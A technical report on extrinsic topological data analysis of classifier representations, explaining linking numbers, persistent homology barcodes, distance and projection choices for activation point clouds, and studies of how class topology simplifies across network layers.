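# Extrinsic topological data analysis of neural network representations

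## What extrinsic topology measures in a trained network

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many pieces or holes it has. Topological data analysis applies the same ideas to finite sets of points, and it usually counts the holes of one shape at a time. Extrinsic topological data analysis studies how several shapes are arranged in the space around them, for example whether one encloses another or whether two are linked like rings in a chain. Researchers have begun to apply it to neural networks trained as classifiers. A classifier has to separate points from different classes, and some arrangements of points are much harder to separate than others.

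### Representations, readouts and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant vector, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to each coordinate of the result. The common ReLU activation, max(0, x), replaces negative numbers with zero, while tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. Both activations are monotone, meaning they never switch between increasing and decreasing.

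An input's representation at a layer is the vector the layer produces for it, and the layer's width is the number of coordinates in that vector. A layer of width 3 maps each photograph to a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, and wider layers do the same in more dimensions, such as 512. A thousand pictures of birds produce a thousand points, which together form the class point cloud for "bird".

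Most classifiers end in a linear readout. It computes a score for each class, a weighted sum of the final representation's coordinates plus a constant, and outputs the class with the highest score. With two classes, the points where the scores tie form a hyperplane, which is a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a plane in three-dimensional space). Ren and Lim (2026) state in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that such a readout classifies two classes perfectly if and only if a hyperplane separates their representations. For perfect classification, the earlier layers must therefore produce representations that a hyperplane can separate.

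A linear probe tests how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network, collected the representations at one layer, and trained a new linear classifier on them to predict the labels. Training the probe does not change the network, and because the training problem is convex, the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost monotonically, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

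High probe accuracy on the training points can be meaningless, because in a layer of width 512 some hyperplane will split any 513 points in general position, whatever their labels. Held-out accuracy is better but still needs a baseline. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which linear probes did well on control tasks with random labels, and Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A property that a probe can decode may also have no effect on the network's output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a representation has formed from the claim that later computation uses it. A probe provides evidence only for the first claim, and testing the second requires an intervention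 that alters the representation to see whether the output changes to match.

A low score is harder to interpret, and topology can help. Suppose a well-trained probe fails to separate two classes. Their clouds may overlap, with some airplanes and some birds mapped to the same points. Later layers cannot separate those inputs, because a feedforward layer's output depends only on the vector it receives.

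The classes may also be disjoint but curved. The standard illustrations come from Christopher Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). Olah trained a small network on two slightly entangled spirals in the plane. No line separates the spirals at the input, but the network's four hidden layers unwound them until a line could. Another example in the essay, a disc of one class inside a ring of the other, is no harder for a probe but much harder for the network. A network with two units per layer and tanh activations can never separate these classes, however many layers it has. Whether later layers can separate entangled classes depends on how those layers are built.

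A more mundane possibility is that the experimenter chose the wrong label. Lee and colleagues describe a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75%, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The information about colour was present, but encoded relative to the current player. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and a single hyperplane handles that sort of either-or combination badly.

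When a nonlinear classifier succeeds where a linear one fails, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the gap to mean that the property is present in nonlinear form. However, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful probe may succeed because of its own power rather than because of the representation. A flexible probe can rule out overlap between classes, but it also cannot distinguish curved classes from entangled ones. It can draw a boundary around a disc in a ring as readily as it can follow a spiral, since the classes are disjoint in both cases.

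### Holes, scales and barcodes

The basic topological description of a shape is its list of Betti numbers. The Betti number in degree 0 counts connected pieces, the one in degree 1 unfilled loops, and the one in degree 2 enclosed voids. A hollow sphere has Betti numbers (1,0,1) because it has one piece, no unfilled loops, and one void. A solid torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, has (1,1,0) because it has one piece, one unfilled loop around the hole, and no voids.

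A point cloud is a set of separate points, so to give it a shape one has to join points that lie close together, which requires choosing what distance counts as close. Persistent homology avoids this choice by using every distance. At each scale r, one joins every pair of points no more than r apart, then fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on in higher dimensions. The result is called the Vietoris–Rips complex. As r increases, the complex grows, and holes appear in it and later close.

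Four points at the corners of a square of side 2 illustrate the procedure. Below r = 2 there are four separate pieces. At r = 2 the four sides appear. Three of them connect the corners into one piece and the fourth closes a loop, so the Betti numbers in degrees 0 and 1 are both 1. The loop is unfilled because, without the diagonals, no three corners are all joined to each other. At r = 2√2, about 2.83, both diagonals appear. Every three corners now span a triangle, the triangles fill the loop, and the Betti number in degree 1 drops to 0.

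This procedure outputs a barcode with one bar for each hole, running from the scale at which the hole appears (its birth) to the scale at which it closes (its death). The square's barcode in degree 1 is a single bar from 2 to 2.83. In degree 0 it has four bars starting at 0, of which three end at 2 and one never ends. Analysts usually treat long bars as real features of the underlying shape and short ones as noise. Conventions for the scale differ. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) joins points at distance up to twice the scale parameter, so on its axis the same loop lasts from 1 to 1.41.

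### Two tori, interlocked or apart

Suppose two circles have radius 1. One is horizontal and centred at the origin, and the other is upright, centred at (1, 0, 0), and passes through the origin. Thickening each into a tube of radius 0.3 gives two interlocked solid tori. Moving the upright torus five units to the right separates them.

Each torus has Betti numbers (1,1,0) both before and after the move. The barcodes of the two classes, computed from points sampled from the tori, do not change either, because the slide preserves every distance within each torus. But a plane can separate the two tori only after the move. Betti numbers are intrinsic invariants, which depend only on the shape itself. Distinguishing the two placements requires an extrinsic invariant, which depends on how the shapes lie in the surrounding space.

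For two closed curves, the simplest such quantity is the linking number. To compute it, we give each curve a direction, stretch a disc across the first, and follow the second around, adding 1 each time it passes through the disc one way and subtracting 1 each time it passes through the other way. In the example, the upright circle meets the horizontal plane at the origin, which is inside the disc, and at (2, 0, 0), which is outside. It therefore passes through the disc once, and the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the directions chosen. After the slide, the circle meets the plane at (5, 0, 0) and (7, 0, 0), both outside the disc, so the linking number is 0. The linking number of two solid tori is the linking number of their core circles.

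Because the linking number is an integer, it cannot change gradually, so it stays fixed as the curves deform, provided they never touch each other. Ren and Lim apply this to classifiers. Suppose a hyperplane separates two closed curves. Then each curve can shrink to a point on its own side without meeting the other. A curve may have to cross itself as it shrinks, but the linking number does not change under a link homotopy, a deformation that allows self-crossings but no contact between different components. Two separate points have linking number 0, so the original curves must also have linking number 0. Therefore, if the representations of two classes form curves with a nonzero linking number, no hyperplane separates them, and the network must unlink them before a linear readout can succeed.

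A nonzero linking number rules out a separating hyperplane, but a linking number of 0 does not guarantee that one exists, since two curves can bend around each other without being linked. It also does not guarantee that the curves can be pulled apart. *MindTopo* (2026), which sets topological puzzles for AI models, gives the Whitehead link as a counterexample. Its two loops are clasped so that their signed passages through each other cancel, giving a linking number of 0, but they cannot be pulled apart unless a loop is allowed to cross itself.

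### Why extra dimensions undo a link

In Olah's example of a disc and a ring in the plane, adding a third unit that responds more strongly near the centre lifts the disc above the ring, so a flat sheet can pass between them. A fourth coordinate likewise allows interlocked rings in three-dimensional space to be separated. A stretch of one ring can be raised in the fourth direction, moved past the place where the other ring would have blocked it, and lowered again. The rings never touch because they differ in the fourth coordinate as they pass.

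But width alone does not do this. If a layer only copies three coordinates into a space of four, the rings still lie in a flat three-dimensional slice. Any hyperplane cuts that slice in a plane or misses it, so the readout does no better. The layers have to compute a new coordinate that differs between the classes, which requires some nonlinearity. Ren and Lim cite approximation theorems showing that ReLU networks one unit wider than the input space can do this for any disjoint compact classes. They remark that such a network only has to approximate a continuous function that takes a different constant value on each class, which need not involve anything like unlinking.

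Two closed shapes of dimensions m and n can have a linking number only in a space of dimension m + n + 1. For example, two curves can link in width 3, two spherical surfaces in width 5, and a point and a circle in width 2. The point and circle are Olah's disc and ring with the thickness removed. Two ten-dimensional closed shapes could link in width 21, but by a general result that Olah cites, any ten-dimensional shapes can be untangled in width 22. For two classes to have a linking number in a layer of width 512, they would need to contain closed pieces whose dimensions add up to 511. I don't expect many classes of images to meet this condition, so narrow layers are the more natural place to look. Ren and Lim note that wide models also contain narrow layers, for instance in the compressed middle of an autoencoder or in the projections inside an attention head.

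### From Olah's essay to "extrinsic TDA"

Olah argued that tanh layers with two inputs and two outputs cannot make a disc and the ring around it separable by a line. If a layer's weight matrix is invertible, the layer is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, and the ring still surrounds the disc afterwards. If the matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and parts of the two classes overlap. The network in the essay still reached about 80% accuracy, and Olah suggested that training would often end in this kind of partial success, with the tangled region stretched thin instead of untangled. The essay also discussed two linked tori, which need a fourth dimension to be unlinked. Olah doubted that such simple links turn up in real data but thought that higher-dimensional versions might.

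Naitzat and colleagues, who credit the essay as their inspiration, added measurements by computing Betti numbers for each class as it passed through the layers of trained networks. One of their synthetic data sets consists of nine pairs of interlocked solid tori. The Betti numbers of each class are (9,9,0) and would be the same if every pair were pulled apart, so they don't detect the interlocking. The barcode of a single class can also make classes seem harder to separate than they are. In *Mixup Barcodes* (2024), Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues observe that each class of handwritten digits has complicated topology, although linear classifiers separate the classes well. They propose a barcode that compares one class with another.

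Olah's proof does not cover ReLU, which maps all negative inputs to zero and so has no inverse. Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, extended the obstruction to ReLU and similar activations for networks no wider than their input space. Ren and Lim then proved it for all continuous monotone activations applied coordinate by coordinate, and showed how a fold avoids it. A fold is a map, such as the absolute value, that lays the two sides of a coordinate axis on top of each other. Ren and Lim also named the subject, using "Extrinsic TDA" for an algorithm that estimates linking between classes from samples.

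Olah has become less optimistic about the approach, writing in a Hacker News discussion titled *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) that a decade of effort on topology had produced little progress, and that the idea that networks represent concepts as directions had been more successful. The newer work only partly addresses that doubt. Its theorems hold and its experiments on synthetic links are clear, but Ren and Lim's test on photographs measures linking after compressing the images to three coordinates, and they call the evidence correlational.

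This report uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in their geometric sense. An intrinsic property belongs to a shape itself, while an extrinsic property depends on how the shape is placed in the space around it. *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* (Hensel, Moor and Rieck, 2021) uses "extrinsic" for topological features extracted from a data set and fed into a model, and "intrinsic" for topological analysis of the model itself. By the survey's definition, the linking number of two classes inside a trained network would be intrinsic, but in this report it is extrinsic.

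With three or more classes, comparing every pair can still miss how they are linked as a group. In the Borromean rings, for example, no two rings are linked, but the three together cannot be separated. Topologists detect such arrangements with Milnor's higher-order linking numbers.

| Question | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What shape does one class have? | Persistent homology | A barcode, from which one estimates Betti numbers |
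| Does one class surround or overlap another? | Image persistence, which follows the holes of one class after the other is added | The mixup: how much the second class shortens each bar of the first |
| Are two classes linked? | Linking number | A signed integer; any value but 0 rules out a separating hyperplane |
| Are three or more classes jointly linked? | Milnor's invariants | Numbers that can be nonzero when every pairwise linking number is 0 |

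## Turning activations into point clouds

Persistent homology and linking numbers both take a set of points as input. To get one from a trained network, an analyst has to choose a layer, a sample of inputs and a distance, and often reduce the number of coordinates. A bad choice usually produces an ordinary-looking barcode rather than an error message, so it helps to know the signs of a bad choice.

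### Layers

Activations are easy to record in PyTorch, a common neural network library. A forward hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen layer produces its output, and it can save that output without changing the network. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a tool for visualising how classes cluster inside a classifier, places its hooks after the activation function. If a layer's weight matrix is invertible, the topology does not change until the activation function is applied, so a recording made before then mostly repeats the previous layer.

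Residual networks add each block's input back to its output, and activations are best recorded after this addition. Ren and Lim trained a small residual network that separates a disc from a ring by folding the plane. The fold appears only in the sum x + 2·ReLU(−x), since the second term alone is monotone. Convolutional layers output a grid of numbers for each channel, and these grids are flattened into a single vector, so a layer with 192 channels on a 4 × 4 grid has width 3,072.

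It is safer to record activations from several layers, because their topology can change greatly with depth. Athreya and Rosen analysed a vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At layer 9 the classes merged into one component soon after points began to join, while at layer 11 the clusters for individual classes lasted over a range of scales. Layer 9 alone would have suggested that the network barely separates its classes. In very late layers, a well-trained classifier tends to squeeze each class into a compact blob with no holes left to measure.

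A class's points may also have collapsed towards a set of much lower dimension than the layer's width. Kalinowski (2026) proposes tests for this in *Calibrated Persistent Homology Tests for High-dimensional Collapse Detection* and calibrates their cutoffs on reference clouds that have not collapsed. Kalinowski considers persistent homology particularly useful when the points gather near a curved set rather than a flat one.

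Activations should be stored at the precision at which the network ran. Naitzat and colleagues point out that rounding turns tanh outputs close to 1 into exactly 1, which merges points that the exact function keeps distinct. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, tanh rounds to 1 for every input above about 3.5. Storing a 32-bit network's activations in bfloat16 to save disk space can therefore change their topology.

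### Inputs and tokens

Naitzat and colleagues could ignore the difference between training and test data because they trained on dense synthetic samples until the networks made no errors on them and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. With real data the difference can be large, since a network may memorise its training examples and separate them in a way that does not extend to new ones. Held-out inputs are the better default, and comparing them with training inputs roughly indicates how much of the structure comes from memorisation.

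Keeping only correctly classified inputs gives cleaner clouds, but at the last layer it guarantees that the bird and airplane clouds are not linked, because the readout's hyperplane separates the remaining birds from the remaining airplanes. At earlier layers, this filter tends to remove the inputs that lie where the classes meet. If the errors are kept, however, a single bird deep in the airplane cloud adds a long bar in degree 0, as though the bird cloud had a second piece. Running the analysis with and without the errors shows whether a feature depends on a handful of them.

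Each class should contribute the same number of points, because a sparser sample has wider gaps between points, which produce longer bars in degree 0. Athreya and Rosen used 200 test images, 20 per class, and repeated their analysis on ten different samples.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produce one vector per token at every layer, so one must also choose which vectors to use as points. If the labels apply to tokens, the natural choice is each token's own vector. Athreya and Rosen took token vectors from 150 sentences of news text, at each of the 12 layers of a BERT language model trained to recognise names. They labelled each token as part of the name of a person, organisation, location or something else, or as not part of a name. Tokens from the same sentence share their context, so such a cloud has fewer independent observations than points.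 To test whether a result is stable, one should therefore resample whole sentences.

If the label belongs to a whole text, the text is usually represented by the last token's vector or the average of all its token vectors. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the entire text, but it also depends on what that token happens to be, such as a full stop. Averaging reduces this dependence but can erase holes, because the average of points spread around a ring lies near its centre. It also tends to make long texts cluster more tightly than short ones, since averages over more tokens vary less. If the pieces of a cloud match text length or final punctuation, the choice of token or pooling is probably the cause.

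Raw activations may not be the best starting point for language models. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes them as giving limited insight and instead maps features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. The points in that map are features rather than inputs, so they do not form a point cloud for each class.

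### Sample size

More points trace a shape more faithfully, but the computation grows steeply. A thousand points contain 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion quadruples, and at large scales the Vietoris–Rips complex includes all of them. Degree 0 needs only the pairs, so it is quick to compute, and it is the only degree Athreya and Rosen compute. Loops also need the triples, and voids need the quadruples as well. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) state that the running time for n points and holes of dimension δ grows as n to the power 3(δ + 1). Doubling the sample therefore multiplies the running time by 64 for loops and by 512 for voids.

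Naitzat and colleagues kept their computations feasible by using a quarter to a third of their training points (11,250 of 45,000 for the interlocked tori) and a single scale instead of a full barcode. Computing one Betti number then took from tens of seconds in a layer of width 5 to 30 minutes in a layer of width 50. Computing the full persistent homology they needed to choose the scale took more than 80 minutes.

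A sample is too small if its long bars change when one redraws or doubles it. When the full set is too large, one can compute distances using every point and then run persistent homology on a subset, which Damrich and colleagues consider a particularly attractive direction. In *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) thin and denoise a cloud in one pass over a grid. They prove that under a certain noise model the barcode stays close to that of the underlying shape, and they tested the method on a 3D shape classification task. I doubt it would carry over directly to a layer of width 512, because almost every point would have its own grid cell.

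### Distances

Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, depends on the scale of a layer, which can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and constants by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing any output. Every Euclidean bar at the rescaled layer then becomes ten times longer. Athreya and Rosen consider Euclidean distance appropriate when something in the network keeps activations within bounds, such as batch normalisation, which standardises each coordinate during training.

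Their default is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They argue that learned representations carry meaning mainly in the direction of the vectors. Cosine distance does not depend on length, so multiplying the whole layer by 10 does not change it. But a linear readout uses length, and the answers to many extrinsic questions depend on it. If one class forms a sphere around the origin and another forms a smaller sphere inside it, the two classes have the same set of directions, so cosine distance cannot show whether one surrounds the other or the two coincide.

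Mahalanobis distance, another option, rescales the cloud so that it varies equally in all directions. This removes the effect of stretched coordinates but also magnifies directions in which the points barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

Naitzat and colleagues connect each point to its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, then define the graph distance between two points as the smallest number of edges on a path between them, regardless of the edges' lengths. They chose this distance because layers stretch some regions and shrink others, and because Euclidean distances in layers of different widths are not on a common scale.

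For example, in the square of side 2 from the previous section, setting k = 2 connects each corner to the two adjacent corners, so neighbouring corners are 1 step apart and opposite corners are 2 steps apart. The loop appears at distance 1 and closes at distance 2. The table compares the loop's bar under this graph distance with its Euclidean bar as the layer is rescaled.

| Change to the layer | Euclidean bar in degree 1 | Graph-distance bar in degree 1 |
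|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 2.83 | 1 to 2 |
| Both coordinates multiplied by 10 | 20 to 28.3 | 1 to 2 |
| One coordinate multiplied by 100 | 200 to 200.01 | 1 to 2 |

Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change which points are nearest neighbours, so the graph barcode stays the same. Uneven stretching can change both. For example, if a layer flattens a finely sampled circle, points on opposite sides become neighbours and the graph can lose the loop.

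The graph distance also requires choosing k and a scale. If k is too small, the graph breaks into pieces, and if it is too large, edges cut across the holes. Naitzat and colleagues knew the true shapes of their synthetic data, so they first chose k to give the right number of pieces and then a scale to give the right number of holes. They used k = 14 for discs in the plane and k = 35 for tori and spheres, joined points at most 2.5 steps apart, and kept these values at every layer. For real data the true Betti numbers are unknown, so one can only check whether a result holds over a range of k and scales.

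A graph used to compare two classes has to include both, since otherwise no path leads from a bird to an airplane. Even then, graph distances don't determine where points lie in the surrounding space, so one cannot compute a linking number from them. Ren and Lim use nearest-neighbour graphs for photographs, but they keep the coordinates and use the graph only to find closed curves. They connect two points only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, which gives a sparser graph that handles uneven density better.

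### Noise in many dimensions

In wide layers, noise can add a lot to the distances between points, and rescaling cannot fix this. If each of d coordinates contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two points grows by 2σ²d on average, however far apart they were originally. For a circle of radius 1 and σ = 0.25, typical distances are as follows.

| Dimensions | Two points at the same place on the circle | Two points on opposite sides |
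|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.20 |
| 512 | 8.0 | 8.25 |

Damrich and colleagues explain that in two dimensions, noise harms persistent homology by pushing points into the middle of the circle, where they fill the hole early. In 50 dimensions the middle stays empty, but all distances become so similar that the circle's bar is no longer than the spurious ones. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a fixed number of points. As the number of noisy dimensions grows, the bars for loops and higher-dimensional holes drift arbitrarily far from their true positions, while their lengths stay bounded.

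These results assume noise spread evenly over the coordinates. A trained network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so "noise" here means variation unrelated to the shape of interest, such as differences in lighting between photographs. The problem is milder if most of that variation lies in a few directions. A histogram of pairwise distances is a quick check, and a single narrow peak far from zero suggests the problem is present. Evenly spread noise also compresses cosine distances, because cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors rescaled to length 1. This weakens one of Athreya and Rosen's reasons for recommending cosine distance, which is that they expect it to remain stable in high dimensions.

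Damrich and colleagues tested possible remedies on five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a circle pinched nearly into a figure eight, a sphere and a torus. They sampled 1,000 points from each, placed them in 2 to 50 dimensions and added noise with σ up to 0.35. For a shape with m holes, their score is the gap between the m-th longest bar and the next one, divided by the length of the m-th. A score near 1 means the true holes stand out clearly. The score is 0 if every hole closes before the scale reaches 1.25 times the value at which that hole appeared.

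For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score with Euclidean distance fell to 0 at σ of about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, Euclidean distance revealed no lasting loop beyond about 30 dimensions. Shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph helped only modestly, probably because a single stray edge across the circle creates a shortcut. (These paths added up Euclidean edge lengths, whereas Naitzat and colleagues count steps, but a shortcut would harm both.)

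Two distances based on random walks worked much better. Effective resistance measures how long it takes to walk at random along the graph's edges from one point to another and back, corrected for how many neighbours each point has. Diffusion distance compares where random walkers starting from the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. A few stray edges barely change either distance, because a walker seldom takes them. Both distances gave excellent scores on the noisy circle and worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance before they also failed. On the torus, effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, though denser sampling restored their advantage. The random-walk distances also scored best on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where loops are expected for biological reasons.

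This is good evidence for using effective resistance, which Damrich and colleagues tend to prefer because its only setting is the number of neighbours. But they report each method at its best settings for each data set, have no proof that random-walk distances overcome the noise, and only suggest network activations as an application. Their test on linked circles also counts the two loops but does not check whether they are linked. The review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that topology works on high-dimensional data only when the chosen representation preserves the data's geometry rather than the noise.

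Another approach changes which loops count as holes. *Topological data analysis using persistent discrete homology* (2025) fills loops of four edges as well as triangles, since noise often creates four-edge loops by chance. This resisted noise better than the Vietoris–Rips complex for dissimilarities that need not obey the triangle inequality, such as cosine distance. However, it also removes small real loops, including the one around the four-point square.

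### Projection

The other common way to handle a wide layer is to reduce the dimension of its activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on, and keeps the first few. Random projection uses a few random directions chosen independently of the data.

PCA usually removes more noise than a random projection does. If PCA projects the noisy circle from 50 dimensions to three and finds the circle's plane, the radius stays close to 1, with noise of 0.25 in each coordinate. A random projection to three dimensions also leaves noise of 0.25 in each coordinate, but it shrinks the circle to an ellipse with a typical radius of about 0.24, so the loop disappears.

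PCA's success depends on keeping the right number of components, which is usually unknown for real data. Damrich and colleagues found that keeping too many brought the noise back and keeping too few destroyed the shape. When they kept as many as the shape needed, PCA did about as well as effective resistance on the circle but worse on the linked circles and the pinched circle. Hiraoka and colleagues study a version of PCA that rescales every kept component to the same size. They prove that the rescaling limits how far the bars can drift as the dimension grows, but also that noise mainly determines the result. Damrich and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the rescaling.

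Any projection can destroy a hole or create one. A circle seen edge-on becomes a line segment, while one turn of a coiled spring, seen from the end, becomes a closed circle. If the coil is short, projecting onto the first two principal components creates this false hole, because the points vary least along the coil's axis.

Projection can distort extrinsic invariants more easily than intrinsic ones, because it can preserve each class's shape and still change how the classes are placed relative to each other. Ren and Lim prove that if two interlocked rings in three dimensions are projected onto a plane, their projections must touch. If they did not, no strand of one ring would cross over a strand of the other, and counting signed crossings would give a linking number of 0. For example, if we project the two circles from the previous section straight down, the horizontal one remains a circle,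 but the upright one becomes a segment that cuts through it. The first class's barcode is unchanged, but the two classes now intersect instead of being linked.

Projection can also create links. If the two interlocked circles are given a fourth coordinate, equal to 0 on one and 0.5 on the other, a hyperplane separates them, and a linear probe could find it. But the points vary least in a direction close to the fourth axis, so PCA to three dimensions discards most of the gap, and the projected circles have linking number 1 or −1. PCA does not use labels, so it can discard a direction that distinguishes two classes if the data as a whole vary little along it.

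Random projections do not solve this. On CIFAR-10, Ren and Lim found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes with random projections, compared with 21 with PCA. The random-walk distances do not help with linking numbers, which require coordinates. Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE or UMAP, which are popular for visualising data, cannot show links either, because two closed curves cannot link in a plane.

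Linear probes trained before and after the projection can show whether it loses class information. If held-out accuracy drops sharply, the projection has discarded a separation that was available to the network, and any linking in the projected cloud may be an artefact. A layer three units wide avoids this problem because its activations need no projection.

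## Persistent homology of each class, layer by layer

Once each class has a point cloud at every layer, one can count each cloud's pieces and holes to see how they change through the network. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pass a sample of inputs through the trained network and collect one class's representations at every layer, counting the input itself as layer 0.
2. Compute the distances between all pairs of points at each layer, and from them a barcode in degrees 0 and 1, and in degree 2 if the computation is affordable. Free programs such as Ripser and GUDHI do this.
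3. Choose a scale and count the bars that contain it. These counts are the Betti numbers at that scale.
4. Plot the counts against depth, then repeat for the other class and for several networks trained from different random starting weights.

The third step causes most of the problems because the Betti number depends on the chosen scale. The four-point square of side 2 has a loop with a bar from 2 to 2.83, so its Betti number in degree 1 is 1 at scale 2.5 and 0 at scale 3. If the Betti number falls with depth, the layers may have closed holes, or they may only have moved the bars away from the chosen scale.

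### How Betti numbers fall with depth

The founding study, by Naitzat and colleagues, used three synthetic data sets with known Betti numbers.

| Data set | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Discs in the plane | Nine discs: (9,0) | The larger disc around them, with nine holes: (1,9) |
| Interlocked solid tori | One torus from each of nine pairs: (9,9,0) | The other torus from each pair: (9,9,0) |
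| Nested spheres | Nine spheres: (9,0,9) | A larger sphere around each and a ball inside each: (18,0,9) |

They trained networks of four to ten layers with ReLU, tanh or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero. For each combination of data set, architecture and activation, they collected at least 30 networks that classified almost perfectly. Since they knew the data's true homology at the input, they chose the scale there and kept it at every layer.

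The Betti numbers of each class nearly always fell to the lowest possible values, one piece and no holes. In a small example with five discs in a square and a ReLU network three units wide, the number of pieces went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 from layer 2 to layer 8. ReLU networks simplified the classes fastest. Tanh networks were slowest and varied most between runs, and their Betti numbers sometimes rose from one layer to the next. Naitzat and colleagues attribute ReLU's speed to the fact that it maps all negative inputs to zero, so a layer can shift a complicated part of a class until all its coordinates are negative and then collapse that part to a single point.

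The loops of the interlocked tori survived more layers than any other feature in the three data sets. The experiment can't separate the effect of the interlocking from the effect of having loops at all, because none of the data sets contains the same tori pulled apart.

Most of the simplification happened in the later layers, while the first layers mainly bent and stretched the classes. Shallower networks concentrated the simplification even more in their last few layers, as the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) also notes. Width mattered less. On the discs, a three-unit bottleneck forced a large drop and narrow networks simplified faster than wide ones, but on the other two data sets width made a negligible difference. Networks narrower than 15 units also failed to train more often, so the comparison includes only the narrow networks that trained successfully.

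### How much simplification an architecture allows

Shallow networks may struggle because they cannot represent complicated enough shapes. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2024) proves bounds on this complexity, measured by the number of pieces and holes in the decision region of a network with one output. The decision region is the set of inputs for which the output is zero or less.

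The construction relies on folding. A layer can map both halves of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval, so any pattern that later layers produce on the interval appears twice in the input, once mirrored. Folding each of d input coordinates into m parts produces mᵈ copies, and the next layer multiplies that number again. The number of holes can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the network if depth can increase, but only polynomially if depth is fixed.

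For a network with d inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, the last at least 4d wide, let M be the product of 2⌊n/2d⌋ over all hidden layers except the last. Some network of that shape has a decision region with on the order of Mᵈ·n_L pieces and Mᵏ·n_L holes of each degree k from 1 to d − 1. The ten-layer networks that Naitzat and colleagues trained on discs have two inputs and nine hidden layers of 15 units. Each of the first eight hidden layers contributes a factor of 6, so M is about 1.7 million, while the data required nine holes. With only four such hidden layers, M is still 216. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why they had trouble training shallow networks.

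Ergen and Grillo choose the weights by hand, so their theorem does not show that training would find them. The theorem also concerns the decision region, which can be simpler than the class it contains. For example, a class made up of two separate discs has two pieces, but a single half-plane contains both discs if they lie on the same side of a line.

### How tanh changes topology

Tanh has a continuous inverse, so it cannot merge two points or close a hole. But the measured Betti numbers of tanh networks also fall, only more slowly.

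Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to rounding of outputs close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer stores tanh as exactly 1 for every input above about 9, and in 64-bit arithmetic for every input above about 19. The stored function is therefore flat at both ends, where it merges points much as ReLU does for negative inputs.

Rounding can change the topology of the stored representations, but it probably does not cause the changes seen in the barcodes. Even without rounding, tanh(10) and tanh(12) differ by only 4 × 10⁻⁹, far less than the spacing between a few thousand sampled points. Persistent homology cannot detect a hole that narrow, whether or not it has closed. The weight matrices can also merge points, even in exact arithmetic. The last layer of these networks maps 15 coordinates to two, so it must map some distinct points of a three-dimensional class to the same point.

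### Real data and the choice of scale

Nobody knows the right scale for real data in advance, so Naitzat and colleagues computed full barcodes at every layer for four real data sets. Their networks had ten layers of ten units and test accuracies of 95–98%. One task was to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits, with the images compressed to 50 principal components. The table gives the sum of the Betti numbers in degrees 0 to 2 for the class of zeros.

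| Scale | Activation | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3.5 | ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They read these figures as confirming the synthetic results, and the figures do so at scale 1.5. But at scale 3.5 the class is one piece without holes from the start, so the network has nothing to simplify. If the scales count steps in the nearest-neighbour graph, as in the synthetic experiments, a class that is one piece at 3.5 must also be one piece at 1.5, because raising the scale never joins separate components of the graph. Nearly all of the 525 features would then be tiny loops and voids, most of which close as soon as points two steps apart are joined, so they are probably noise.

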